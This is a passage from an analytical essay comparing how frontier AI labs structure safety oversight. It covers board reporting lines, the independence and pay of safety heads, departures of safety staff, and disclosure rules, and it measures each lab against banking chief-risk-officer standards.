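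The policy also has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Both have to approve a risk assessment and the plans that follow from it, which suggests that either can block a release. But if the chief executive can replace the officer, he can end the officer's block by doing so. Under the OCC's heightened standards for large US banks, the head of risk should take such a dispute to the directors.

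### What the board and the Trust hear

Anthropic publishes its main document on severe risks, the Risk Report, every three to six months. Staff with expertise in each risk draft it, and colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. After approving it, they promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of the directors.

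Sending the feedback to the directors is a good idea because if a biologist on the staff thought the tests were too easy, they can read her objection in her own words. Anthropic also shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who would notice if the published version left out something important. Until July it had promised the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but it decided some of the material was too sensitive.

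The weakness is that the directors usually hear about a decision after it is made. Risk Reports don't accompany each release. If Anthropic publishes one in January and releases a model in March, the next report could come as late as July. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner for a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, and the Trust receives regular briefings between reports. But the policy doesn't require the officer to consult the directors before an ordinary release.

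The one exception is that both the board and the Trust have to approve the Risk Report when a "marginal risk" argument plays a "major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as an additional oversight commitment for special cases. The argument is that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already as dangerous. For instance, a model might give a novice real help in making a pathogen, while a rival already sells one that helps just as much. Every lab can use this argument at the same time, and each can be right about its own model while the total danger keeps rising.

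This gives outsiders a veto, but only if someone first decides that the argument played a major role. The chief executive and the officer approve the report, so they will probably decide this, and they could avoid the vote by giving other reasons more weight. The directors and trustees would still receive the report afterwards and could dispute the classification, but the model might already be on sale.

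The Trust gained three further rights in April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). It can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, it approves the choice of reviewers, and it is entitled to regular briefings. The first is the most useful to a worried officer, because a trustee who hears of a dispute can get a second opinion without the chief executive's consent. Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only when a report covers a model that has passed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information.

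Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a separate process for staff to report possible breaches anonymously to the officer. Anthropic has since added other recipients, and if a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may tell the public.

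The quarterly update is much like a bank's report on breached limits, and directors receive it whether or not they ask. But it depends on somebody making a report. A chief risk officer's staff look for breaches themselves, and Anthropic's equivalents are the regular internal review and the yearly outside check on procedure.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors

The Trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The shares carry no right to profits and no general vote on other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither managers nor investors can ordinarily vote them out.

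According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the board had seven seats in early October. Common shareholders had elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Trust, which had filled three with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan.

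The Trust's fourth board seat was vacant, which mattered because the chief executive, Amodei, breaks ties. If the Responsible Scaling Officer refused to approve a release and the dispute went to a board of six, the Trust's three directors could side with the officer and the other three with Amodei. He would then cast the deciding vote in a dispute he was part of. With the fourth seat filled, the Trust's directors would have had a majority of four to three. Anthropic may change the tie-break when it lists its shares, but the simplest remedy is for the Trust to keep its seats filled.

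The Trust had a vacancy of its own. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four trustees in October:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs a global health charity;
- Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, the astrophysicist.

Bernanke probably knows the banking rules as well as anyone, since the Federal Reserve first proposed Regulation YY's risk management requirements while he was in charge. But none of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the Trust still looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds can tell whether a process was fair, but they will need help from the officer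 or an outside reviewer to judge whether a test of a model's biology skills was hard enough.

The remaining seat on the Trust had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The move may have been proper, but if trustees can go on to senior jobs at the company, some may want to stay on good terms with the managers they are meant to oversee. A waiting period of a year or two would help. The agreement that governs the Trust isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it restricts such moves.

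None of the Trust's published powers directly protects the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy gives the Trust no vote on the officer's appointment or dismissal, and Anthropic doesn't promise to tell it why an officer left. The Trust could still act indirectly by removing directors who had let the chief executive sideline the officer, or by making clear that it would. That is a drastic step, and trustees would take it only if they had heard the officer's side.

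Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the Trust in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. An officer who relies on the Trust therefore depends partly on the founders' willingness to tolerate it.

### Anthropic on the first three tests

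Anthropic partly passes the first test, a direct line to the board or its risk committee. The officer and the chief executive jointly send written Risk Reports to the board and the Trust after both have approved them, which is more than OpenAI has promised its head of safety. But if the officer and the chief executive disagree, there may be no approved report to send, and the policy gives the officer no right to approach the directors alone.

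The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell when Anthropic filed to go public, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. The Trust put both on the board and neither has a management job at Anthropic, so the committee's independence compares well with that of the one the Basel Committee recommends, which may include executives. The officer is the obvious person to report to it. But two members is very few for a company whose investors expected a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and if one were absent, the officer would be reporting to a single director.

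The policy doesn't provide for private meetings between the officer and directors, which is the second test. Someone has to brief the Trust regularly, and that may well be the officer, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the chief executive will be absent. A director must receive any complaint about the officer, but the officer has no guaranteed way to take a complaint about the chief executive to a director.

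The third test is whether the officer has no other executive job. Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, when he was already chief science officer. His predecessor, Sam McCandlish, had been chief technology officer. Anthropic's current policy doesn't name the officer, and Kaplan may since have handed the post on. If he still has both jobs, Anthropic clearly fails the test. It could easily afford a separate officer. A chief science officer's main achievement is a better model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge whether that model is too dangerous to release.

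Money adds to the conflict. Suppose a co-founder owns 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, a stake of $15 billion. If delaying a release took 1% off the company's value, the delay would cost him

$$0.01 \times \$15\text{ billion} = \$150\text{ million}.$$

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because someone who plans to give money to good causes also has reasons to want more to give.

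Anthropic applies a much stricter standard to the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. Neither they nor their bosses may have a financial interest in the company, and the reviewers may not have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. A co-founder could not meet the financial condition. Most of the staff own shares, so it would be unreasonable to expect an employee to meet it in full, but Anthropic evidently accepts that a financial stake can distort judgement about risk.

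There are two decent arguments for giving the post to someone like Kaplan. He understands the models, so nobody in research can easily mislead him. He is also very hard to dismiss. The filing gives seven co-founders control of the Founder LLC, which will hold a majority of the ordinary votes. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mann is not among them. Anthropic has usually counted eight co-founders, including Mann and Kaplan, so Kaplan is almost certainly one of the seven. He can argue with Amodei as a fellow owner, which no hired risk officer could do.

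Kaplan has this protection because of his share in the Founder LLC, not because of his post. If Anthropic next appointed a scientist from outside, she would have no such share, and the policy would give her none of the security Kaplan had. The banking rules are meant to protect whoever holds the job. But they are designed to stop a chief executive from bullying the risk officer, and they would do little about a risk officer who sincerely shares the chief executive's ambitions.

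### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names no officer, council or chair. When a model reaches one of the capability levels that Google DeepMind tracks, the company may release it publicly only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't define that function. Its three-sentence section on governance essentially states that responsibilities are clear and that escalation procedures exist.

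An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called this section thin. In February 2025, Google DeepMind named three bodies that might approve its response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. It assigned one of them, its AGI Safety Council, to review periodically how the company carried out the framework. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) The April 2026 version lists a "description of our internal governance structure" among its additions but no longer names the three bodies.

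In a post on its approach to safety, Google DeepMind (2025) said that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which recommended safety measures. The council worked with the Responsibility and Safety Council, then co-chaired by the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the head of responsibility, Helen King.

Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) described a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. It isn't clear who chairs either body, or whether the AGI Futures Council has replaced the AGI Safety Council or sits above it.

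If testers at Google DeepMind believed a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, the Launch Review forum might still decide that the safeguards were good enough. In a bank, the chief risk officer could take a similar dispute to the board risk committee. The testers could use the escalation procedures mentioned in Google DeepMind's framework, but an outsider can't tell where those procedures lead. The AGI Futures Council includes Alphabet directors, so it might hear about the dispute, but Google presents it as a complement to the launch reviews, not as a place to appeal against them.

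Under the framework, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a material risk that safeguards have not dealt with. The framework includes no similar provision for informing Alphabet's board. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to the framework may or may not include the board.

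Google DeepMind and Anthropic treat marginal risk differently. Google DeepMind lists rivals' models among the factors it may consider when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A similar model already offered by another company with weaker safeguards counts in favour of release. Anthropic sends decisions that rely heavily on this argument to its board and the Trust. Google DeepMind's framework leaves them to the same unnamed function that handles any other release.

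On the first test, Google DeepMind has a connection to Alphabet's board but no officer with a direct line to it. Legg, the closest thing to a head of safety in 2025, presumably reported to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Hassabis reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to the directors. The AGI Futures Council may shorten this route by putting directors and managers in the same meeting.

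The council is also a poor way to meet the second test, because a safety executive who attended it would be speaking in front of Google's senior managers. The framework doesn't provide for a private session with only the directors, though one would be easy to add.

The 2025 arrangements would trouble a bank supervisor on the third test. Legg's title covers the science of building AGI as well as its risks, much as Kaplan's did at Anthropic. The Basel Committee specifically names the chief operating officer, Ibrahim's post, among the executives who should not also serve as chief risk officer. Her case is milder because she co-chaired a council and was not sole head of risk. A committee can reduce the effect of one member's conflict of interest, but it also makes it harder to tell who was responsible for a bad decision.

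Alphabet could easily fix much of this. In 2025 it agreed to set up a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit over its antitrust troubles. The head of the Launch Review forum, or whoever leads the testing, could naturally report to that committee every quarter.

### Meta and xAI

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta committed to stop developing any model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, until it had reduced the risk. Reviewers from several disciplines could examine the risk assessment, and a "leadership team" would then ask for more testing, require better safeguards or approve the model. The framework did not make any one executive responsible for the assessment. Meta has since reorganised its AI work and may well have changed the process.

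Businesses normally leave such decisions to a leadership team, and banks' executive committees approve large risks too. But a bank's committee hears from an executive whose only job is to assess the risk, and who can go to the directors afterwards. Meta's 2025 framework included no next step for reviewers if the leadership team approved a model over their objections.

xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It intended to appoint "risk owners", with one person each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is better than a vague collective responsibility, because if the cyber safeguards fail, everyone knows whom to ask. But in the language of the three lines of defence, a risk owner usually belongs to the first line. xAI's framework created something like the heads of three lending desks. It didn't create an officer to challenge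 them or to consider how the three risks combine.

SpaceX's takeover of xAI in February 2026 put another layer above xAI's risk owners. Before the takeover, a risk owner had to get past Elon Musk to reach xAI's directors. Now the directors with final authority are SpaceX's, and most of their business is rockets and satellites. They probably know a good deal about managing dangerous technology, since rockets can explode, but they may have less time for a disagreement over how to test a chatbot for knowledge of viruses.

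Based on these documents, both companies appear to do poorly on the first test. Meta's 2025 framework went no higher than the leadership team, and xAI's assigned risks to owners but gave them no route to the board. On the second test, neither framework provided for private meetings with directors, although either company could hold them informally.

The third test is harder to apply because neither Meta's nor xAI's framework established a single head of safety. At Meta, the result depends on whether members of the leadership team also ran the teams building the model, and at least one probably did. At xAI, a risk owner who was also an engineer on the model would have the kind of second job the Basel Committee wants to avoid, but a full-time specialist would not. California and European law now require large developers to describe parts of their governance, which may have led both companies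 to write more precise rules since 2025.

### What a line to the board is worth when founders control the votes

The banking rules send the chief risk officer to the board because the board can overrule the chief executive. This works less well if the chief executive chooses the board. Many technology companies have two classes of shares, one with a single vote each for the public and another with ten votes each for the founders. A founder who owns 13.5% of the shares, all of the ten-vote kind, has

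$$\frac{10 \times 13.5}{10 \times 13.5 + 86.5} \approx 61\%$$

of the votes and can elect every director without anyone else's support. This is roughly Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta, where he is both chief executive and chair of the board.

If Meta's head of safety told the directors that Zuckerberg had ignored a dangerous test result, the independent directors might agree, and they could legally vote to delay the release or even dismiss him as chief executive. But he could replace them at the next annual meeting, or sooner if the company's rules allow it. Directors who know this will probably be selective about when they oppose him.

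At SpaceX, Musk's position was even stronger before the merger, when he held more than three quarters of the votes, according to filings with the US communications regulator. Control is less concentrated at Alphabet, where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes. Neither has a majority alone, and the chief executive is Sundar Pichai. A warning that Pichai was suppressing a problem would therefore reach a board he doesn't control. The board would be less independent in judging a warning about a project Page and Brin had pushed for, because together they can outvote the other shareholders.

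Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, places Anthropic in the same tradition. Anthropic's plan has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one. The Founder LLC will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Under the ten-vote system, a founder loses the majority after selling down to less than one eleventh of the shares. Anthropic's founders could sell nearly all their shares and keep their majority, because the Class F share has no economic value and its votes don't depend on how many shares they own. The Class F share disappears only after most of the founders have left.

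But the 50.1% doesn't extend to the Trust's seats. If the board stays at seven, the founders can decide three seats and the Trust four. If the Trust has filled all its seats, an officer who takes a warning to Anthropic's board can therefore hope to persuade a majority whose jobs don't depend on the chief executive. An officer at Meta has no such majority to persuade. This is the strongest point in Anthropic's favour, though it would help the officer much more if the policy included a right to take warnings to the board.

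Daniela Amodei also chairs Anthropic's board and is to sit on its nominating and governance committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Nasdaq exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the power over its board held by the Trust, a body meant to keep managers in check, and the exemption allows a manager to join the committee.

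Reporting to the board still has some value at a founder-controlled company. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, can be personally liable if they knowingly ignore warnings that the company is breaking the law. A written report makes it hard for them to claim they didn't know. However, lawsuits against directors on these grounds rarely succeed, and they protect the company and its shareholders, not outsiders whom a dangerous model might harm. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so its directors face different rules.

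Directors can also resign. If one leaves a listed American company over a disagreement about how it operates, the company has to disclose the circumstances. A founder who can replace any director may still hesitate to have directors resign publicly over a safety dispute. Directors can exert this pressure only if they know about the dispute, so the officer's access to them matters even when they can't win a vote.

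Regulators can go further, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Meta, then called Facebook, in 2019. To settle a privacy case, the company had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, whose members a simple majority could not remove. The committee approves the officers who run the privacy programme, and only the committee can dismiss them. Zuckerberg can't, even though he controls the company's votes. The order gives Meta's privacy officers a protection that the Basel Committee recommends for chief risk officers, but it doesn't cover severe risks from AI models.

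## What protects a safety head's job and pay?

None of the five labs appears to have published a rule requiring its board to approve the removal of its head of safety, or a promise to announce that removal. US securities law requires a listed company to report the departure of certain senior officers, but the requirement covers a head of safety only if she is among the best paid, and the company need not explain why she left. Labs also pay senior staff partly in shares, so a head of safety may lose money if she recommends a delay, and much more if she loses her job.

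### Four ways to leave the post

News reports often blur the differences between dismissal, resignation, reassignment to another job, and a reorganisation that removes an officer's post or makes it less important. When Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI in July 2026, PYMNTS called it a resignation in its headline, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), while Engadget described it as part of a reorganisation, and both may be right.

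At a bank that follows the Basel principles, the board or its risk committee approves the "appointment, dismissal and other changes" to the chief risk officer's position. The four events fare differently under that phrase:

- The board votes on a dismissal, and the bank announces it and discusses the reasons with its supervisor.
- A reassignment is one of the "other changes", so it also needs a vote. The bank should probably announce it too, since the officer has lost the position even if she keeps a salary.
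- A large bank can't abolish the post and still follow the principles. A reorganisation that keeps the post but cuts its duties or rank also needs a vote.
- The board can't refuse a genuine resignation. It votes only on the successor, and the bank has no duty under this rule to announce the departure.

At a bank, the board's vote on dismissal protects only the chief risk officer. It doesn't cover the officer's deputy or an analyst who writes an unwelcome report.

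### Departures since 2024

A Gizmodo timeline and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cover many of the OpenAI departures below. The table also includes some people who worked on safety but did not lead the assessment of severe risks, because reports often call both groups safety leaders.

| Person, post and date | Event | How the public learned | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
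| Jan Leike, co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024 | Resignation; OpenAI then dissolved the team | His own posts | Safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" |
| Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, July 2024 | Reassignment | Press reports, then a post by Sam Altman | A new research project; no public complaint from Madry |
| Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, October 2024 | Reassignment; he remained chief technology officer | Company notice | To concentrate on his other job; no complaint |
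| Miles Brundage, leader of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, October 2024 | Resignation; OpenAI disbanded the team | His own essay | Limits on what he could publish; a wish to work independently |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's head of preparedness, 2025 | Reassignment | His own posts | New work inside OpenAI; no complaint |
| Vincent Stark, xAI's head of product safety, winter 2025–26 | Departure | His own post | None |
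| Mrinank Sharma, leader of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, February 2026 | Resignation | His own letter | A world "in peril" from several crises, including AI |
| Joshua Achiam, leader of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, February and July 2026 | Team disbanded and Achiam reassigned as chief futurist; resignation five months later | Press reports | No complaint reported by Gizmodo or Axios |
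| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, July 2026 | Departure during a reorganisation | Press reports of a staff memo | OpenAI cited a need for coordination; no complaint reported from Heidecke |
| Sandhini Agarwal, former leader of safety teams at OpenAI, July 2026 | Departure | Press reports | None reported by Axios |
| Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, August 2026 | Departure | A Financial Times report | None reported by Axios |
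| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI safety researchers, autumn 2026 | Dismissal | A Wall Street Journal report, then a company statement | OpenAI said they mishandled sensitive information |
| David Robinson, leader of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, October 2026 | Resignation | His own essay in The Atlantic | Too little care as the company rushes between launches |

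Four of the safety heads held posts similar to that of a bank's chief risk officer: Madry, Quiñonero Candela and Heidecke at OpenAI, and McCandlish at Anthropic. Three moved to other work or kept another job at the same company, and the fourth left during a reorganisation. There is no public evidence that either company dismissed any of them. A rule that sent only dismissals to a board might therefore have made no difference, but a rule that also covered "other changes" would have sent at least the three reassignments to a board.

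Those boards might well have approved all three. Madry was a professor with a strong research record, and a new research project could have been a good use of his time. McCandlish's handover to Jared Kaplan looks like an ordinary division of work between co-founders. A vote would still have been useful because somebody would have had to explain the change to directors beforehand and say who would take over.

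Only McCandlish's move clearly became public through a company notice. In the other cases, outsiders mostly found out from the person or a journalist, so the list probably leaves out people who left without saying so publicly. It includes no one from Google DeepMind or Meta, but this doesn't show that their heads of safety are more secure. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name an officer, so outsiders could easily miss a change in who holds the role.

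### The reasons people gave

Brundage gave one of the fuller explanations for leaving OpenAI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he objected to the company's growing restrictions on what he could publish, and thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he worked outside the industry. He did not openly attack OpenAI, and he thanked Altman for commenting on a draft. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models for his new work, but he had not decided whether to accept because doing so might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

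Sharma's letter was much more general. *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (intelligibberish, 2026) quotes his warning about a series of interconnected crises. He also wrote that people at Anthropic faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but did not accuse the company of breaking a particular rule.

Robinson's essay is harder to reconcile with the banking approach. He led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on his resignation by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. He spent three and a half years at the company and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Yet he blamed the trouble mainly on culture, which he thought went deeper than any particular rule or new law.

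*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes passages in which Robinson praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working. He argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer works as models become more capable. He wanted labs to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models.

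If Robinson is right, a head of safety with a secure job and a fixed salary could still fail, because colleagues would treat each of her objections as another obstacle to the next launch. Bank cultures can create the same problem, but banks' rules are based on the assumption that an officer who can't easily be fired will object anyway.

OpenAI told CBS News that it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang for handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), they allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation, and OpenAI did not say what the information was. 爱范儿 reports that Achiam, who had already left OpenAI, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom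 to reveal technical secrets, but argued that whether dismissal was justified depended heavily on the kind of information. That seems right, because sharing a method for building more capable models would be a different matter from sharing evidence of a hidden safety failure.

When a company doesn't explain why an executive left, other people offer their own explanations. An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI's recent executive departures were an overdue removal of weak leaders. The source did not distinguish the safety executives from the head of sales, and deserves little weight. But an officer who left over a safety dispute would find such a remark hard to answer without breaking confidences. A short official statement would protect her reputation and, if the move was routine, protect the company from speculation.

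The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman telling the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. This may be a candid account of how his outlook differs, but it is too general to explain any one departure.

### Who votes, and who has to be told

The fourth test is whether the board controls appointment and removal. OpenAI has no published rule that gives its board or its Safety and Security Committee a vote on who leads safety. The committee has a right to approve safety matters, but it is unclear whether that right covers this decision. At least three people have held the title of head of preparedness since late 2023, and a bank supervisor would want an explanation for that much turnover in a chief risk officer's post.

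Anthropic's policy does not specify who appoints or removes the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the officer is also a senior executive, the board may well have a say over the executive job, as boards commonly do. But the chief executive might still be able to take away only the safety role, without a board vote. Adding one sentence to the policy could give the vote on that role to the board's safety and risk committee.

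The published frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not establish a single head of safety, so a board has no such post to protect. These companies could start by naming someone to that role.

Basel's rule covers the position of one officer, not every change in a bank's risk teams, and a board could vote on that position in a single meeting. There is a reasonable argument against requiring a board vote on every change at an AI lab, because labs reorganise often as their work changes quickly. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told Wired that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate than ever. Gizmodo, which quotes him, accepts that a young industry may need to keep moving its safety checks around, and says there is no direct evidence of a hidden motive behind Heidecke's exit.

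No lab's own rules seem to meet the fifth test, disclosure of removal. Disclosure takes little effort. In its 2024 notice about McCandlish, Anthropic named the old and new officers and explained the change in a couple of sentences.

### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record that SpaceX, xAI's parent, set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years. OpenAI was also preparing to list, but Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, expected Anthropic to list first.

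A listed American company must file a Form 8-K after certain important events that happen between its regular reports. Item 5.02 of the form covers the departure of the chief executive, president, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or chief operating officer, and of anyone who does a similar job under another title. It also covers the "named executive officers", whose pay the company most recently had to disclose in detail. These are usually the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other best-paid executive officers. The company must report any of these departures within four business days.

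A chief risk officer or head of safety is on the list only if they earn enough and are an executive officer, roughly someone who runs a major part of the company or makes policy for it. Kaplan might qualify at Anthropic because of his other job. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI and is probably three levels below the chief executive, might not count as an executive officer. Safety staff at Google DeepMind and xAI work inside much larger groups, so they are even less likely to be among their parent companies' best-paid officers.

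Because disclosure is tied to pay, a lab could weaken this protection while trying to make its head of safety more independent. If it paid her a good salary but no shares, she would earn much less than the other executives and drop off the list, and the company could then dismiss her without filing anything.

For the officers it covers, Item 5.02 requires the company to disclose only the fact and date of the departure. The company must disclose a disagreement only when a director resigns. The item applies when a covered officer "retires, resigns or is terminated from that position", so it seems to cover a reassignment. It wouldn't cover a reorganisation that left the officer in place and put a new manager above her.

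Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022, but the terms of her exit didn't become public until March 2023. The bank disclosed them in a document for shareholders shortly before the bank collapsed.

Once a company is listed, its executive officers also have to report their trades in its shares, usually within two business days. 爱范儿 notes that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Securities law already requires much of that from executive officers, but none of it from researchers or middle managers.

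### Salary and shares

OpenAI's December 2025 listing for a head of preparedness offered a salary of $555,000 plus equity (shares or rights to them). It gave no figure for the equity, which may be worth much more than the salary.

The Basel principles cover who approves a chief risk officer's pay and what it should depend on, but they set no cap. EU law normally caps variable pay, such as bonuses and shares, at the person's fixed pay for the year, or at twice that if shareholders agree. The bank must defer at least 40% of a large bonus for several years and can cut it if losses appear. Under European guidelines, risk staff should receive mostly fixed pay. The UK abolished its cap on variable pay in 2023.

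No lab publishes comparable limits for its head of safety. To see what share-based pay might do, suppose that a head of safety earns $555,000 a year and holds 100,000 shares. Anthropic's first-day closing price, just over $97 according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, is a convenient figure to use, although her holding is invented. Her shares are worth $9.7 million. Now suppose she recommends delaying a release by three months, and the news lowers the share price by 5%. She loses

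$$100{,}000 \times \$97 \times 0.05 = \$485{,}000,$$

which is more than ten months' salary. If the price fell by only 1%, she would lose $97,000.

These paper losses disappear if the price recovers before she sells. Share prices also move a lot for other reasons. Anthropic sold its shares to investors at $83 and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Between that opening and the day's close, a holding of 100,000 shares lost about $1.4 million. Someone used to such swings may not worry much about a 5% loss.

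Losing the job could cost her far more. Companies usually hand over shares in stages, and an employee who leaves gives up those she has not yet received. If she had yet to receive 40,000 of the 100,000 shares, dismissal would cost her $3.88 million, about seven years' salary. She therefore has a stronger financial reason to please the person who can dismiss her than to protect the share price. Bankers can also lose deferred bonuses when they leave, but under the EU limits a bank's head of risk should have much less at stake relative to salary.

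Even shares an employee already owns may be at risk. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the equity of departing employees who would not agree not to criticise the company. After the news site Vox revealed this, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares this way, but the threat alone would have given a departing safety executive a strong reason to stay silent.

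### Can shares make a safety head more careful?

A good counterargument is that equity gives the head of safety a reason to prevent disasters that a fixed salary does not. Someone who owns shares for many years has a stake in the company's survival, and a catastrophic accident could destroy the value of those shares.

Suppose that releasing the model now, without the delay, adds a probability $p$ of an accident that would cut the share price by 60%. The delay costs her 5% for certain. Her shares give her a reason to delay only if

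$$0.60\,p > 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 8.3\%.$$

At a 10% risk the reply holds, since delaying the release serves both her financial interest and the public's. At 4%, she would still do better financially, on average, by supporting the release, though most people would think a 4% chance of a catastrophe far too high. Even if the accident made the shares worthless, she would gain financially from the delay only if the added risk was above 5%. That threshold stays the same however many people the accident hurts, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

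Equity also works better as a safeguard if the head of safety can't sell her shares soon. In *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, Dina (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. In the example, that would bring in $970,000 and leave her with 90,000 shares that could lose value after a later accident. Selling also reduces what she loses from a delay, so a head of safety with few shares has less reason to fear either an accident or a delay.

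Evidence from banks gives the reply little support. In a 2011 study of the financial crisis, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that US banks did better when their chief executives' incentives were more closely aligned with shareholders' interests, and some sign that they did worse. The study covered bank chief executives rather than risk officers or AI lab staff, but many of these executives lost fortunes on shares they had kept, so owning the shares had not made them cautious enough.

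A lab could keep some of the benefit of paying its head of safety in shares and remove most of the danger. It could pay her mainly in cash, with a smaller grant of shares that she can't sell for five years. She would keep the grant if the company dismissed her without the board's approval. The board's compensation committee would set the amount, so that no executive who wanted an earlier launch could reduce it.

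### Budget and computing power

The sixth test also covers the officer's budget, which at an AI lab includes computing power. A safety team with plenty of staff but too few chips can't run its experiments. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. When Leike resigned the next year, he said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Safety teams can also run short of time. Meyer, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch.

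A bank's board should approve the risk budget, but neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's frameworks give the head of safety a budget that managers can't cut. A lab's board could protect safety work by approving a minimum number of chip-hours and testing days for each major model, and requiring the chief executive to get its permission to go below either minimum.

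## Does AI law require an independent risk officer?

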